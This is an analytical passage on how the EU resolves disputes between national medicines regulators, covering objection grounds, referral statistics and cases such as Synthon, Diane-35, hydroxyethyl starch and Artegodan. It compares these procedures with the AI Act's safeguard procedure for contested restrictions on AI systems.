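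The CHMP has more choices than the Commission does under Article 81 of the AI Act. It can recommend refusal, a change to the information for doctors and patients, or approval on conditions such as a further study. If some states have already approved the medicine, the CHMP can recommend that they keep, amend, suspend or revoke those approvals, including the reference state's.

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination, which new rapporteurs carry out. It cannot submit new data at this stage, but it can ask the CHMP to consult a group of outside experts.

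The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member state representatives, who can block it by a qualified majority. If the Commission departs from the scientific opinion, it must explain why. Together, the steps from objection to decision take roughly six to eleven months, and a re-examination can add about four more. The Union safeguard procedure for contested AI restrictions is faster on paper, but it gives national governments no comparable vote and does not guarantee an independent scientific opinion.

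### What counts as a potential serious risk

The 1993 directive let a state object if a medicine might present a "risk to public health". It defined that phrase only by reference to quality, safety and efficacy, so almost any doubt would qualify. Since 2004 the risk must be both potential and serious. Lawmakers told the Commission to define the new term, which it did in its *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006).

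Under the guideline, there must be a "significant probability" that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A hazard is serious if it could:

- cause death or threaten life;
- put a patient in hospital or prolong a stay there;
- cause lasting or significant disability or incapacity;
- cause a birth defect, or permanent or prolonged signs in people exposed to the medicine.

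Agencies must weigh the hazard against the medicine's benefits, so a dangerous cancer drug may pass where an equally dangerous painkiller would not.

The Commission then describes the situations in which such a risk mainly arises. The evidence may not support the claim that the medicine works, or a generic medicine (a copy of an existing one) may lack adequate proof that it is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it in the same way as the original. The safety data may not address important problems, or the level of risk may itself be unacceptable. Production controls may be too weak to rule out a major defect. The overall balance of risk and benefit may be unfavourable, or the product information may mislead doctors or patients so much that safe use is in doubt.

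The guideline also limits the grounds on which a concerned state can object. Differences in national administrative or scientific requirements do not justify an objection, and neither do internal national policies, unless they reveal a serious risk. Failure to follow a European scientific guideline does not automatically justify one either. Above all, a concerned state must show why the proposed approval is dangerous, rather than ask whether it could improve on the reference state's assessment. It may rely on particular risks in its own country that the file overlooks.

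The definition and the list of situations do not fully match. A hay fever tablet with weak proof of efficacy is unlikely to put anyone in hospital, yet missing proof of efficacy is on the list. "Significant probability" also has no numerical threshold, just as Article 15 of the AI Act sets none for "appropriate" accuracy. The guideline therefore leaves room for judgement, but it limits the grounds for objection and requires the objecting state to explain its reasons.

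### What agencies can still argue about

Suppose Portugal is the reference state for a generic blood pressure tablet, and the Finnish agency is reluctant to accept it. The agency can object that the company tested bioequivalence in too few volunteers to show that the copy matches the original, which is a disagreement about evidence that specialists from other countries can check. It cannot object that Finnish doctors prefer a different drug, that its own guidance calls for one more study, or that it would have written a clearer leaflet.

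States can still disagree about how much risk to accept, because a state can argue that the balance of risk and benefit is unfavourable. But it has to name the hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, and defend the estimate before colleagues who have read the same file. If a CHMP majority disagrees and the Commission follows the majority, the dissenting state must accept the result. An agency with a low tolerance for risk can still present that caution as doubt about the data, and the Commission concedes in the guideline that agencies may interpret the same data differently. The rules do ensure that the disagreement ends and that the reasons are recorded.

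A decision also limits later disputes about the same medicine. If the company then seeks to extend its approval to more countries, their agencies can object because of serious risks, but not on grounds that an earlier referral already covered.

### The price of refusing: Synthon

The rules leave little room for disagreement about what the law means, as the Court of Justice made clear in *Synthon* (C-452/06) in October 2008. Synthon, a generics company, had a Danish approval for its version of paroxetine, an antidepressant that SmithKline Beecham sold under its own brand. The Danish agency had accepted the two products as "essentially similar", so Synthon could rely on the original maker's trial data instead of running its own trials. Synthon asked the United Kingdom, then a member state, to recognise the approval, but the British authority refused because it did not consider the products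 essentially similar.

The Court held that a state may refuse recognition only because of a risk to public health, and only through the directive's procedure for such objections. It reasoned that mutual recognition would lose "all meaning" if states could reassess all or part of an application. Advocate General Bot, who advised the Court on the case, had argued that the system rests on mutual confidence and that a state asked to recognise an approval has no discretion beyond the health exception.

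The Court also held that the British refusal was a sufficiently serious breach of EU law to make the state liable for damages. It awarded none itself, and a company in Synthon's position still has to prove before a national court that the breach caused its loss. Even so, the ruling changed the incentive that had undermined the early procedures, because an agency that refused on a ground of its own choosing could now cost its government money.

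Courts later extended the principle. In *Astellas Pharma* (C-557/16, 2018), a dispute about how long the original medicine's data remained protected, the Court of Justice ruled that once states in a decentralised procedure have acknowledged their agreement, none of them may question the outcome when it issues its national approval. Germany's Federal Administrative Court had reached a similar conclusion about recognition in a 2013 case on a veterinary medicine.

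The drawback of the *Synthon* rule is that one agency's mistaken reading can spread. Companies choose their reference state, and agencies compete for the fees, so some legal scholars fear a "race to the bottom" in which companies seek out the fastest or least demanding assessor. Röttger-Wirtz reports this as a concern but gives no measurements to confirm it. Under the AI Act's silence rule, the stricter decision spreads by default, whereas medicines law favours the positive assessment and relies on the serious-risk objection to catch mistakes. Concerned states therefore have to read the file closely enough to notice mistakes.

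Court review of the result has gaps. The coordination group adopts no formal decision to contest, and a court in a concerned state can almost never review the reference state's assessment. Once the Commission has decided, the company can sue in the EU courts, but a competitor or the maker of the original medicine can get the decision reviewed only if a national judge asks the Court of Justice whether it is valid. Röttger-Wirtz and a co-author have called this a "roulette wheel of access to judicial review", since nobody can tell at the start which route a case will take.

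### The 2026 reform

New legislation will change some of these steps, but until its provisions apply, agencies will continue to settle disputes under Article 29 of the 2001 directive. Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The Council adopted the package in September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Member states must write the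 directive into national law.

The compromise text of the reform, which the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, keeps reference states, a coordination group and binding Commission decisions. It also lets an agency examining an application consider evidence from outside the company's file, which could make it harder for the company to steer the first assessment.

Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, an undated summary on a legal news site, describes two further changes, though the adopted text may differ in detail. First, a state that the company left out could ask to join a decentralised or mutual recognition procedure for "justified public health reasons". At present the company chooses which states take part, so it can avoid an agency that it expects to object. Second, in the decentralised procedure, the authorities could end the examination within 90 days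 if the company's data are too poor or too immature to assess. If the company then did not fix the application by the reference state's deadline, the application would count as withdrawn, so some weak applications would drop out before any concerned state had to decide whether to object.

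## How often are medicine disputes escalated, and how do they end?

National agencies seldom take disagreements over new medicines to the coordination group, and most of the disputed medicines are eventually approved. The fullest count is in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015), which examined all 10,392 procedures for new approvals that finished between 2006 and 2013. In 377 of them (3.6%), at least one state still saw a potential serious risk to public health at the end of the normal procedure, so the case went to the coordination group.

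### The number of disputes since 2006

Agencies referred 86 cases to the coordination group in 2006, 93 in 2007 and 84 in 2008. The number fell to 44 in 2009 and 15 in 2010, and was 20 in 2013. The yearly number of finished procedures roughly doubled between 2006 and 2013, so the share that led to a referral dropped from 14.5% to 1.6%. Nearly all of that drop happened in 2009 and 2010. The share averaged 1.1% from 2010 to 2013, so it was slightly higher in 2013 than in the years just before.

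Referrals to the coordination group seem to have kept falling. The European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020), by the consultancy EY, found a decline between 2010 and 2017. Ebbers and colleagues counted no decline between 2010 and 2013, so it must have come later, unless the two teams counted differently. Individual disputes have also become harder to follow, because the CMDh stopped updating its public table of referrals in November 2014. Readers now have to look for a particular case in the minutes of the group's meetings.

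Disputes now very rarely reach the CHMP. The annexes to the European Medicines Agency's annual report for 2025 (2026) list ten referrals of human medicines that were open at some point in the year. Nine concerned medicines already on sale, and only one, over a melatonin product called Melatomed, arose because agencies could not agree on an approval. The CHMP took it up on 16 October and finished 56 days later, on 11 December. The annex does not give the outcome. Between 2006 and 2013, the committee received about 13 such disputes a year. A single year may be unusual, but the drop does not come from a lack of applications. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), national agencies approve 90% of the medicines that enter the EU market, mainly generics that use the two procedures.

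### How the disputes ended

Of the 377 disputes that Ebbers and colleagues studied, the coordination group settled 272 by consensus. Its members agreed to approve the medicine in 239 of those cases, and in the other 33 the agencies refused the application or the company withdrew it. The remaining 105 disputes went to the CHMP, which backed approval in 68 and rejected 37. In total, 307 of the disputed medicines won approval and 70 did not. Those 70 made up less than 1% of all the applications companies made.

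Objections succeeded much more often before the CHMP (35% of cases) than in the coordination group (12%), as one would expect if the group had already settled the easier cases. Still, a state that maintained its objection through the CHMP stage lost about two times in three and then had to accept the medicine.

Even when a medicine was approved, the objecting state could still secure restrictions, such as fewer permitted uses or a narrower group of patients. Ebbers and colleagues did not count these restrictions. They also warn against treating a refusal as a breakdown of the system, because it may have kept a poor product away from patients. They recorded which side prevailed but did not investigate whether that side was right.

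The type of objection made a large difference to the result:

| Main objection | Disputes | Refused or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence with the original medicine | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Balance of benefit and risk | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Quality or manufacturing | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Product information or procedure | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Several of these at once | 88 | 15 (17%) |

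Surprisingly, the medicines were approved in all 19 disputes in the benefit and risk group that the researchers classed as safety concerns. So were all 12 medicines in disputes about dosage. In 18 cases an agency argued that the overall balance of benefit and risk was negative, and only one of those applications failed. Applications failed more often, in 7 of 34 cases, when the objection was that the company had too little data for the uses it claimed.

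With only 19 cases, an unbroken run of approvals would not be very strange even if one safety dispute in seven normally ended in refusal. Some of the 88 disputes with several objections must also have involved safety concerns. But the pattern makes sense. Agencies can often deal with a safety concern by adding a warning or excluding some patients, and a company can agree to that within the coordination group's 60 days, which is too short to run a missing study. Most of these medicines were also copies of products that doctors had prescribed for years, so an agency that called the substance too dangerous would have had to explain why the original was still on sale.

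Agencies succeeded more often when they disputed the evidence than when they disputed how much risk to accept. Those that pointed to a gap in the file, such as a trial with the wrong comparison, prevailed about a third of the time, while those that accepted the data but judged the risk too high almost never kept the medicine off the market. Binding arbitration over medicines has therefore tended to override the more cautious state on how much risk to accept, though perhaps after requiring a stricter leaflet.

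The type of application mattered in a similar way. Agencies disputed 10.5% of applications that rested on a full set of the company's own studies, compared with 3.1% of those for generics. But once in dispute, only 6% of the full applications failed, compared with 20% of the generics. New trials give agencies more to argue about, whereas a generic usually depends on one question, whether the body absorbs it like the original, and EU guidance sets numerical limits for this. Ebbers and colleagues note that many of the equivalence disputes concerned results outside those limits, sometimes from well-designed studies. With a fixed limit, an agency has little to argue about when a product passes and a strong case when it narrowly fails.

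### Large differences between reference states

Five countries acted as reference state, the country that makes the first assessment, in more than three-quarters of the disputes. Outcomes varied widely depending on the reference state.

| Reference state | Disputes | Refused or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 (5%) |
| Germany | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| Denmark | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 (12%) |
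| Sweden | 37 | 0 |
| All others | 86 | 22 (26%) |

Denmark led the assessment in one dispute out of seven but in 29 of the 70 that ended in refusal or withdrawal. It is tempting to conclude that the Danish agency passed weak applications and that companies chose it for that reason, but the data cannot support this. Ebbers and colleagues did not know how many procedures each agency had led in total, so there is no way to tell whether Danish assessments drew more objections than others. The agencies also handled different kinds of medicines, and the researchers could not adjust for that. A few companies that each filed several products on the strength of one poor study could account for much of the Danish figure. (The researchers' own affiliations include the Dutch agency, which comes out of the comparison well, although the underlying records are public.)

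Companies' choice of countries may also explain why failed applications involved fewer concerned states (a median of 5.5) than successful ones (a median of 8). More states should mean more chances for an objection, but Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies expect trouble with doubtful applications and so apply only in selected countries.

### Why disputes became rarer

Part of the fall reflects a change in procedure. Most applications in 2006 and 2007 used mutual recognition, but from 2008 most used the decentralised procedure, in which no state has yet approved the medicine. Agencies disputed 8.6% of the mutual recognition cases and only 1.8% of the decentralised ones. Ebbers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A reference state may be reluctant to reopen product information it has already approved, and a company with no existing approval to lose may be more willing to withdraw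 and reapply with different claims or in different countries.

This shift cannot explain the whole fall, so disputes must also have become rarer within at least one of the procedures. If the two rates had stayed constant, the overall rate could never have exceeded 8.6%, whatever the mix of procedures, but it was 14.5% in 2006.

Ebbers and colleagues attribute the fall in disputes mainly to learning. Companies learned what agencies would object to and submitted better applications, while agencies learned to reach agreement earlier. The Commission's 2006 guideline on serious risk narrowed the grounds for objection, and each decided case made the next one easier to predict. Ebbers and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had only totals for undisputed applications. Agencies went on referring more than 80 cases a year for two years after the guideline appeared, so the new definition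 did little by itself at first. Accumulated experience fits the delay better, since agencies had sent 263 disputes to the coordination group by the end of 2008. But experience builds up gradually, and disputes fell by more than 80% in two years, so something more sudden may have contributed.

Early withdrawal is a less reassuring explanation, because the disagreements would still exist but be missing from the statistics. If a company withdraws its application before day 90 of a mutual recognition procedure, or day 120 of a decentralised one, the coordination group does not report the case. To estimate how often this happens, Ebbers and colleagues surveyed 58 companies in two trade associations, one for research-based firms and one for makers of non-prescription medicines. Sixteen replied, with information on 208 procedures. About 11% of the applications had failed before any referral, and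 5% had gone to the coordination group. In another 10%, the company had withdrawn from one or more countries, usually continuing in the rest. The companies said most withdrawals were unrelated to safety.

If that 11% held for all 10,392 procedures, more than 1,100 applications would have failed without an open dispute, compared with the 70 that failed in one. The survey is weak evidence for this estimate because almost three-quarters of the companies did not answer, and the European association of generics makers declined to take part, although generics made up 78% of all the applications. The estimate has some support from the survey's referral rate, which is close to the true one, and from a separate study of decentralised applications filed in the Netherlands, which found that about 10% failed. But the companies gave totals rather than yearly figures, so the survey cannot show whether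 early withdrawals increased as referrals fell.

The fall in disputes is better explained by agencies resolving more disagreements among themselves, helped by better applications, than by companies withdrawing hopeless cases earlier. Agencies referred 307 cases from 2006 to 2009, of which 53 failed, and 70 from 2010 to 2013, of which 17 failed. Companies have most reason to withdraw applications they expect to lose, so if earlier withdrawal had been the main cause, failures would have fallen much more steeply than approvals after a dispute. Instead, failures fell by about two thirds and approvals by about four fifths. Early withdrawal may still have played some part, since a company can also give up on a case it would have won if the dispute would take most of a year.

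Companies can also avoid disputes by filing separate applications, with claims that suit different groups of countries. EY gives the example of ibuprofen, which one country accepts for back pain and another accepts only for migraine. Patients in the two countries then get different advice about the same drug. Half of the coordination group's experts who answered EY's survey said that diverging national approaches affected procedures, and 15 of 22 national agencies agreed that these differences could add to the burden. For example, some countries asked companies to prove equivalence with a product on their own market even when a European reference product existed. The low number of referrals in the 2010s therefore did not mean that national agencies read the rules identically.

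### Three rulings on old medicines

Decided cases can do the most to prevent later disputes where written guidance is missing, as one small area of medicines law shows. A company may seek approval for an old substance using only published literature, without running its own trials, if doctors in the EU have used the substance for at least ten years and the evidence shows that it works and is acceptably safe. EU law calls this "well-established use". There was no specific guideline on how much literature is enough or how closely it must match the product, so agencies were in much the same position as AI authorities that must judge "appropriate" accuracy without a standard. Borg, Laslop and colleagues (2014), several of them officials at national medicines agencies, reviewed the cases in *Reflections on Decisions Made on the Well-Established Use of Medicinal Products*.

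The first case concerned the antiviral ribavirin. iQur wanted approval for capsules and tablets, with Denmark as the reference state, and the dispute reached the CHMP in December 2007. The publications iQur submitted for its intended use were mostly pilot studies in small groups of patients, many of whom had already relapsed or failed to respond to treatment. The studies also covered ribavirin products with different formulas. The CHMP concluded that ten years of use had to mean extensive ordinary use for the condition in question, excluding clinical trials, special supply to individual patients and early access programmes. It also found that iQur had not shown why studies of other products applied to its own. The Commission refused approval in October 2008.

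In May 2011 agencies sent the CHMP a dispute over Alapis's oral solution of the steroid dexamethasone. Nobody disputed that doctors had used the drug for decades, and the company supplied more than 180 publications. But most of them concerned tablets, and some states argued that the results could not be applied to a liquid without further data linking the two. Alapis used a method from the rules for generics, which let a company replace a comparison in human volunteers with laboratory tests if the substance is highly soluble. It showed how the drug dissolves and crosses membranes, and that the other ingredients did not affect absorption. The CHMP accepted this, and the Commission allowed the approval that October.

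The dispute over Vitabalans's 10 mg tablets of loratadine, an antihistamine, reached the CHMP two months later. Loratadine's long use was again beyond question, but most of the published trials did not identify the product that patients had taken. Like Alapis, Vitabalans tried to make the link with laboratory data. The CHMP rejected this because loratadine is not in a class of substance for which the method is valid. The company also had a study comparing its tablets with Clarityn, the original brand, but the ratio of loratadine levels in the blood did not stay within the accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25. The Commission refused approval in December 2012. Borg and colleagues remark that the product could be seen as a generic that had failed its test, since much of the literature concerned Clarityn.

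Two later disputes arose despite the ribavirin ruling, again over whether the literature fitted the product. But the disagreement had narrowed by 2011, when the company and the objecting states were arguing about what kind of data could link old studies to a new product. By the end of 2012, the decisions included examples of both a successful and an unsuccessful link. Borg and colleagues could turn them into practical advice for applicants, for instance that literature on a single formula is easier to rely on than literature on many.

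This kind of arbitration helped less when the dispute was about the law. Borg and colleagues also describe Orphacol, a treatment for rare inherited disorders of bile acid production, which went through the centralised procedure. In December 2010 the CHMP recommended approval based on published reports of a few patients, because collecting more data was not feasible. The Commission refused approval, reasoning that a company could not combine a literature-based application with the exception for rare conditions where full data are impossible to obtain. An EU court ordered the Commission to reverse that decision in July 2013, more than two and a half years after the CHMP's recommendation.

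It is hard to measure how far such rulings prevent later disputes. Ebbers and colleagues expect that they do, and Borg and colleagues thought that a guideline for literature-based applications was not necessarily needed, since agencies had already handled some 500 of them. Yet between 2006 and 2013 agencies disputed 6.6% of these applications, about twice the rate for generics, which have a detailed guideline. Some of the difference probably arises because a collection of old publications is harder to judge than one study designed for the purpose. A ruling binds states only for the medicine concerned. When an agency applies the ruling's reasoning to another old substance, it does so because it expects the CHMP to decide the same way again.

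## What happens when one country restricts a medicine already on sale?

A member state that wants to suspend a medicine for safety reasons must normally request an EU review if other member states also allow the medicine. A committee of safety specialists makes a recommendation, and the national agencies vote on it. If they are not unanimous, the European Commission issues a decision that binds every state, including the one that requested the review. Most EU-level arbitration over medicines is now of this kind.

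A national suspension therefore affects only one country until an EU body has reviewed the evidence. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a national restriction extends to all 27 member states if nobody objects within three months.

### The two routes

Two articles of Directive 2001/83/EC cover these disputes, Article 31 as the general route and Article 107i as the urgent one. The European Commission's *Union Referral Procedures* (2016) sets out how they differ.

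| | Article 31 | Article 107i |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Doubts about quality, safety or efficacy that affect the interests of the Union | Safety data that call for urgent action |
| Who can start it | A state, the Commission or the company | A state or the Commission |
| Time for the committee's recommendation | 60 days, which the committee can extend to 150, plus pauses for the company's answers | 60 days |
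| Re-examination at the company's request | Yes | No |

A state must start the urgent procedure if it is considering suspending or revoking an approval, banning supply or refusing a renewal. It must also do so if a company reports that it is taking a product off the market because of safety concerns. If the state only wants to lower the dose or narrow the use, it needs to start the procedure only if the matter is urgent. A state deals alone with a medicine that is approved nowhere else. Either review can extend to all products with the same active substance, and a company can stop the review only by withdrawing its product from every member state.

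While the review runs, a state can suspend the medicine and prohibit its use on its territory if urgent action is needed to protect public health. It must give its reasons to the Commission, EMA and the other states by the next working day. The suspension can last until the final EU decision.

Safety data go to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which monitors the side effects of medicines in use. PRAC can recommend new warnings, further studies, narrower use, suspension until the company meets certain conditions, or revocation. Its members vote if they cannot agree, and the dissenters' reasons accompany the recommendation. If all the products have national approvals, the recommendation then goes to the coordination group, which has 30 days to take a position. (If the review includes a medicine with a single EU-wide approval, the CHMP gives the opinion instead.)

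When the coordination group is unanimous, the member states carry out the agreement themselves, without a Commission decision (European Medicines Agency, *Referral procedures*, 2025). Otherwise the majority's position goes to the Commission, and the states normally have 30 days to comply with its decision. The group may depart from PRAC's advice, but it must explain its scientific reasons in detail.

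A single objecting state has less power in a safety dispute than in a dispute over a new approval, because safety disputes can be settled by majority vote. One state that holds out against a new approval can send the case to the CHMP for a fresh scientific opinion. A lone vote against the majority in a safety dispute cannot trigger a new scientific review, and only makes the outcome a binding decision instead of an agreement among agencies.

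### Diane-35: France acts alone

Diane-35 is a hormone pill that Bayer sells for acne and that also prevents pregnancy. Like other pills containing oestrogen, it raises the risk of blood clots. Germany first approved it in 1985, and by 2013 it or a generic version was approved in every EU state except Cyprus. The product information differed between countries. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report cyproterone acetate/ethinylestradiol (2 mg/0.035 mg) containing medicinal products* (2013), a European working party agreed on a common warning about clots in 2002, but only 11 of the 15 member states at the time adopted it in full.

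On 30 January 2013, the French medicines agency, ANSM, announced that it was starting to suspend Diane-35 and its generics (ANSM, 2013). It considered the risk of clots too high for an acne treatment and objected that doctors were widely prescribing the pill purely as a contraceptive, which the French approval did not cover. According to the member of parliament Genevard (*Question écrite n° 19669*), French doctors and others had reported 113 cases since 1987, four of them deaths. The suspension was to take effect within three months. That was long notice for an urgent danger, but women who stopped the pill overnight would have risked unwanted pregnancies. On 4 February, France asked for an urgent review under Article 107i.

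Bayer's own trials were too small to help much. They recorded no clots at the marketed dose among about 2,450 women, but they covered only about 4,200 years of use, in which about three clots would be expected. PRAC relied more on studies of women in ordinary care. The pooled studies recorded 148 clots in veins over 231,165 years of use, or 64 a year per 100,000 users, roughly five times the rate among women who took no hormonal pill. On these figures, the pill would cause about 50 extra clots a year per 100,000 users, and since 1% to 2% of such clots are fatal, at most about one extra death. The risk was 1.5 to 2 times as high as with older contraceptives containing the hormone levonorgestrel, and probably similar to that of several newer contraceptives.

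In May, PRAC voted by 31 to 1 to keep the medicine on sale but limit it to fewer patients. Doctors could prescribe it for excessive hair growth, or for moderate to severe acne linked to male hormones if creams or antibiotics had failed, but no longer for hair loss. Women with a history of clots or an inherited tendency to them were not to take it. PRAC also told the companies to study why doctors prescribed it and whether the new measures worked.

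The only vote against came from Isabelle Robine, the French member, who had helped lead the assessment. She accepted the committee's estimate of the risk but objected that the evidence of benefit in acne was thin, that the contraceptive trials fell short of modern standards, and that unclear labelling exposed women to the risk for longer than necessary. Her argument depended heavily on how doctors used the pill, and the data on this conflicted. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a French newspaper for pharmacists, reported misuse in 80% of cases before the suspension. In two international studies that PRAC considered, about 60% of users said they took the pill for acne and 20% to 28% for contraception. Both sides could have been right if French doctors prescribed it differently from doctors elsewhere.

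ANSM then went ahead with the suspension and said it would apply until the Commission decided (ANSM, *Diane 35 et ses génériques*, 2013). At the end of May, the coordination group backed PRAC by 26 votes to 1 (European Medicines Agency, *Benefits of Diane 35 and its generics outweigh risks*, 2013). The Commission confirmed the result on 25 July, less than six months after the French request. States normally have 30 days to comply, but ANSM did not lift the suspension until January 2014. The pill returned to French pharmacies after eight months (Burger, *Bayer says reintroducing Diane-35 in France*, Reuters, 2014).

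France's reading, the strictest, was rejected, but other countries had to accept narrower uses and stronger warnings, and French consumption had already fallen by 80% just before the suspension took effect. Large Danish studies had strengthened the evidence on clots since 2002, but PRAC treated the risk as known. France and the other states disagreed mainly about how much of that risk was acceptable in an acne treatment. A vote ended the dispute, but the French agency's director said that the agency's opinion had not changed, as Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported.

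### Hydroxyethyl starch: restrictions that hospitals did not follow

Hydroxyethyl starch infusions replace fluid in patients who have lost blood. Reviewers examined them in 2013 after trials found more deaths among patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and more kidney injury requiring dialysis among critically ill patients. Reviewers examined the infusions again in 2018 and 2022.

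| Year | PRAC's advice | Coordination group | Outcome | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Suspend, then restrict | Restrict | No use in sepsis, burns or critical illness, and 24 hours at most | Trials on deaths and kidney injury |
| 2018 | Suspend, twice | Suspend, then keep on sale | Training, controlled access for hospitals, warnings on the packaging | Hospitals still used it in patients at risk |
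| 2022 | Suspend | Suspend | EU-wide suspension, with an optional delay | Hospitals did not follow the 2018 rules either |

PRAC first advised suspending hydroxyethyl-starch infusions in June 2013, according to Bionity's *PRAC recommends suspending marketing authorisations for infusion solutions containing hydroxyethyl-starch* (2013), a copy of EMA's press release. Later that year it accepted restrictions instead, so that surgical and trauma patients could still receive the infusions, and the coordination group agreed by majority. The restrictions depended on doctors in thousands of hospitals checking a patient's condition before using a familiar product.

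The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2018) followed PRAC's finding that hospitals were still giving the infusions to critically ill patients and people with sepsis. PRAC advised suspension in January 2018, and the coordination group endorsed the advice on 26 January, as Mondaq reported.

In April, however, the Commission asked PRAC whether a suspension would leave some patients without a suitable treatment, and whether further safeguards could work. PRAC again recommended suspension, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee maintains recommendation to suspend hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion*. This time a majority of the coordination group voted against suspension, and the infusions stayed on sale with the new controls listed in the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl starch (HES) containing medicinal products*. The outvoted members objected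 in the CMDh's *Divergent statement* that the decision contradicted PRAC's scientific recommendations.

The majority's choice in 2018 is harder to defend than the one in 2013. In 2013 nobody yet knew whether hospitals would respect the limits, so it made sense to keep the medicine available to patients who might benefit. By 2018 there was evidence that written limits had failed. The new controls were tougher and let makers supply only accredited hospitals, but they still relied on staff to choose the right patients.

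Regulators required the companies to study what happened next. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2022), PRAC concluded that hospitals were still departing from the product information despite the extra measures, with a possible increase in deaths. PRAC advised suspension on 10 February 2022, a majority of the coordination group agreed on 23 February, and the Commission issued its decision on 24 May. Because the evidence came from a compulsory safety study, the case followed a related procedure under Article 107q, which also goes from PRAC to the coordination group and then to the Commission.

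The Commission let any state postpone the suspension for up to 18 months if the state considered this necessary for public health. Such a state had to monitor the 2018 controls, and the company had to stop supplying any hospital that broke them. The Commission could therefore decide whether to suspend the infusions while giving states some flexibility on timing. Article 81 of the AI Act does not expressly give it the same power over AI systems.

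The strictest interpretation prevailed almost nine years after PRAC first recommended suspension. In January 2018, Almashat, a researcher at the American consumer group Public Citizen, had already called PRAC's renewed advice to suspend "nearly five years too late". Nobody has published a reliable count of the patients harmed in the meantime, and some surgical patients may have benefited from the infusions. The first of the three disputes, in 2013, was about what the infusions do to the body, while the later two were about whether hospitals followed the rules.

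### Amfepramone: a withdrawal that the court annulled

The Court of First Instance's *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) describes the history of amfepramone, an appetite suppressant related to amphetamine. In May 1995, Germany asked the EU's medicines committee (the CHMP's predecessor) to examine this group of drugs. German officials suspected that they caused pulmonary hypertension, an often fatal rise in blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. In 1996 the committee advised keeping the drugs on sale, but only for patients with a body mass index of at least 30 and for no more than three months. It accepted the average weight loss of 2 to 5 kg after short treatment as a benefit. The Commission ordered the new limits that December.

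In November 1997, Belgium reported heart valve disorders in patients who had taken appetite suppressants, mostly in combination. In May 1998, the committee's safety working party found no causal link with amfepramone and no change in the drug's benefit. A month later, new guidance on testing weight-control drugs came into effect, and the committee started to apply a tougher criterion: a treatment counted as effective only if patients kept off a significant amount of weight for at least a year. Patients could take amfepramone for only three months, so it had little chance of meeting this criterion.

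The committee recommended withdrawal in August 1999. Four members dissented and proposed a suspension while the companies ran the long-term trials they had offered to do. On 9 March 2000, the Commission ordered member states to withdraw amfepramone and related drugs within 30 days. Germany withdrew the product of a small company called Artegodan on 11 April.

Artegodan and other companies sued, and on 26 November 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled the decisions for those companies' products. It gave two independent reasons, and each sets a requirement for anyone who arbitrates between national regulators.

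### What Artegodan requires of an arbitrator

The arbitrator needs a clear legal power to decide. The Commission had relied on an article about medicines approved through the mutual recognition system, but the companies held purely national approvals. It argued that its 1996 decision had harmonised these approvals and so brought them within its control. The judges disagreed, because the 1996 review had begun as an optional consultation, and a state does not give up its right to decide by asking for advice. They also held that lawmakers had to grant the power expressly, and that a general reference to the interests of the Community, as the EU then was, did not do so.

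The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled against it on narrower grounds in *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003). The 1996 decision had changed only some clinical details in the product information, and such a partial change could not turn a national approval into one granted under the EU system.

EU lawmakers have since closed this gap. Both current routes cover purely national approvals, and a Commission decision under either binds the states. These routes replaced the old article's successor in July 2012, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Referral procedures*. An AI arbitrator would also need express power to bind the states, which the AI Act gives the Commission over contested restrictions but not over contested clearances.

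According to the Court of First Instance, the authority must also show that an approved medicine no longer deserves its approval, and the company does not have to keep proving that it does. Under the precautionary principle, the authority must act if new data raise serious doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy and those doubts lead to an unfavourable assessment of its benefits and risks. "Solid and convincing evidence" for reasonable doubt is enough, even if scientists still disagree.

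But the doubts must be based on new evidence. The Commission accepted that the data on the drugs' effects were the same in 2000 as in 1996, and that the known risks had not changed. It had changed only the criterion for judging efficacy, because of what it called a new consensus among doctors. The judges held that a change of consensus cannot justify a withdrawal unless it is based on new data or information. They allowed one exception, for an authority that acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong, but the Commission still maintained that its 1996 decision was right.

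The judges also doubted that the consensus existed in the form the committee claimed. The guidance concerned trials of new drugs, and the national guidelines dealt with obesity treatment as a whole, including diet. Neither established that a drug must work for a year by itself to count as effective.

This evidence rule has less legal authority than the rule on legal powers, because the Court of Justice upheld the judgment only on the ground that the Commission lacked power and did not rule on the rest. The reasoning also depends on prior approval. A company has already proved its medicine's benefits to a regulator, so the judges presumed that the balance of benefits and risks stayed favourable until new evidence suggested otherwise. Most high-risk AI systems will have had no such check, so a court might protect them less. The rule is easier to justify once the Commission has examined a particular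 system and cleared it. If the Commission could then reverse itself whenever expert opinion shifted, no provider or national authority could rely on its rulings.

However, regulators sometimes tighten their standards for good reasons. Under this rule, a product that would fail today's test can stay on sale because nobody has collected new data about it. An authority could restrict the product under the exception for admitted mistakes, but it may be reluctant to do so.

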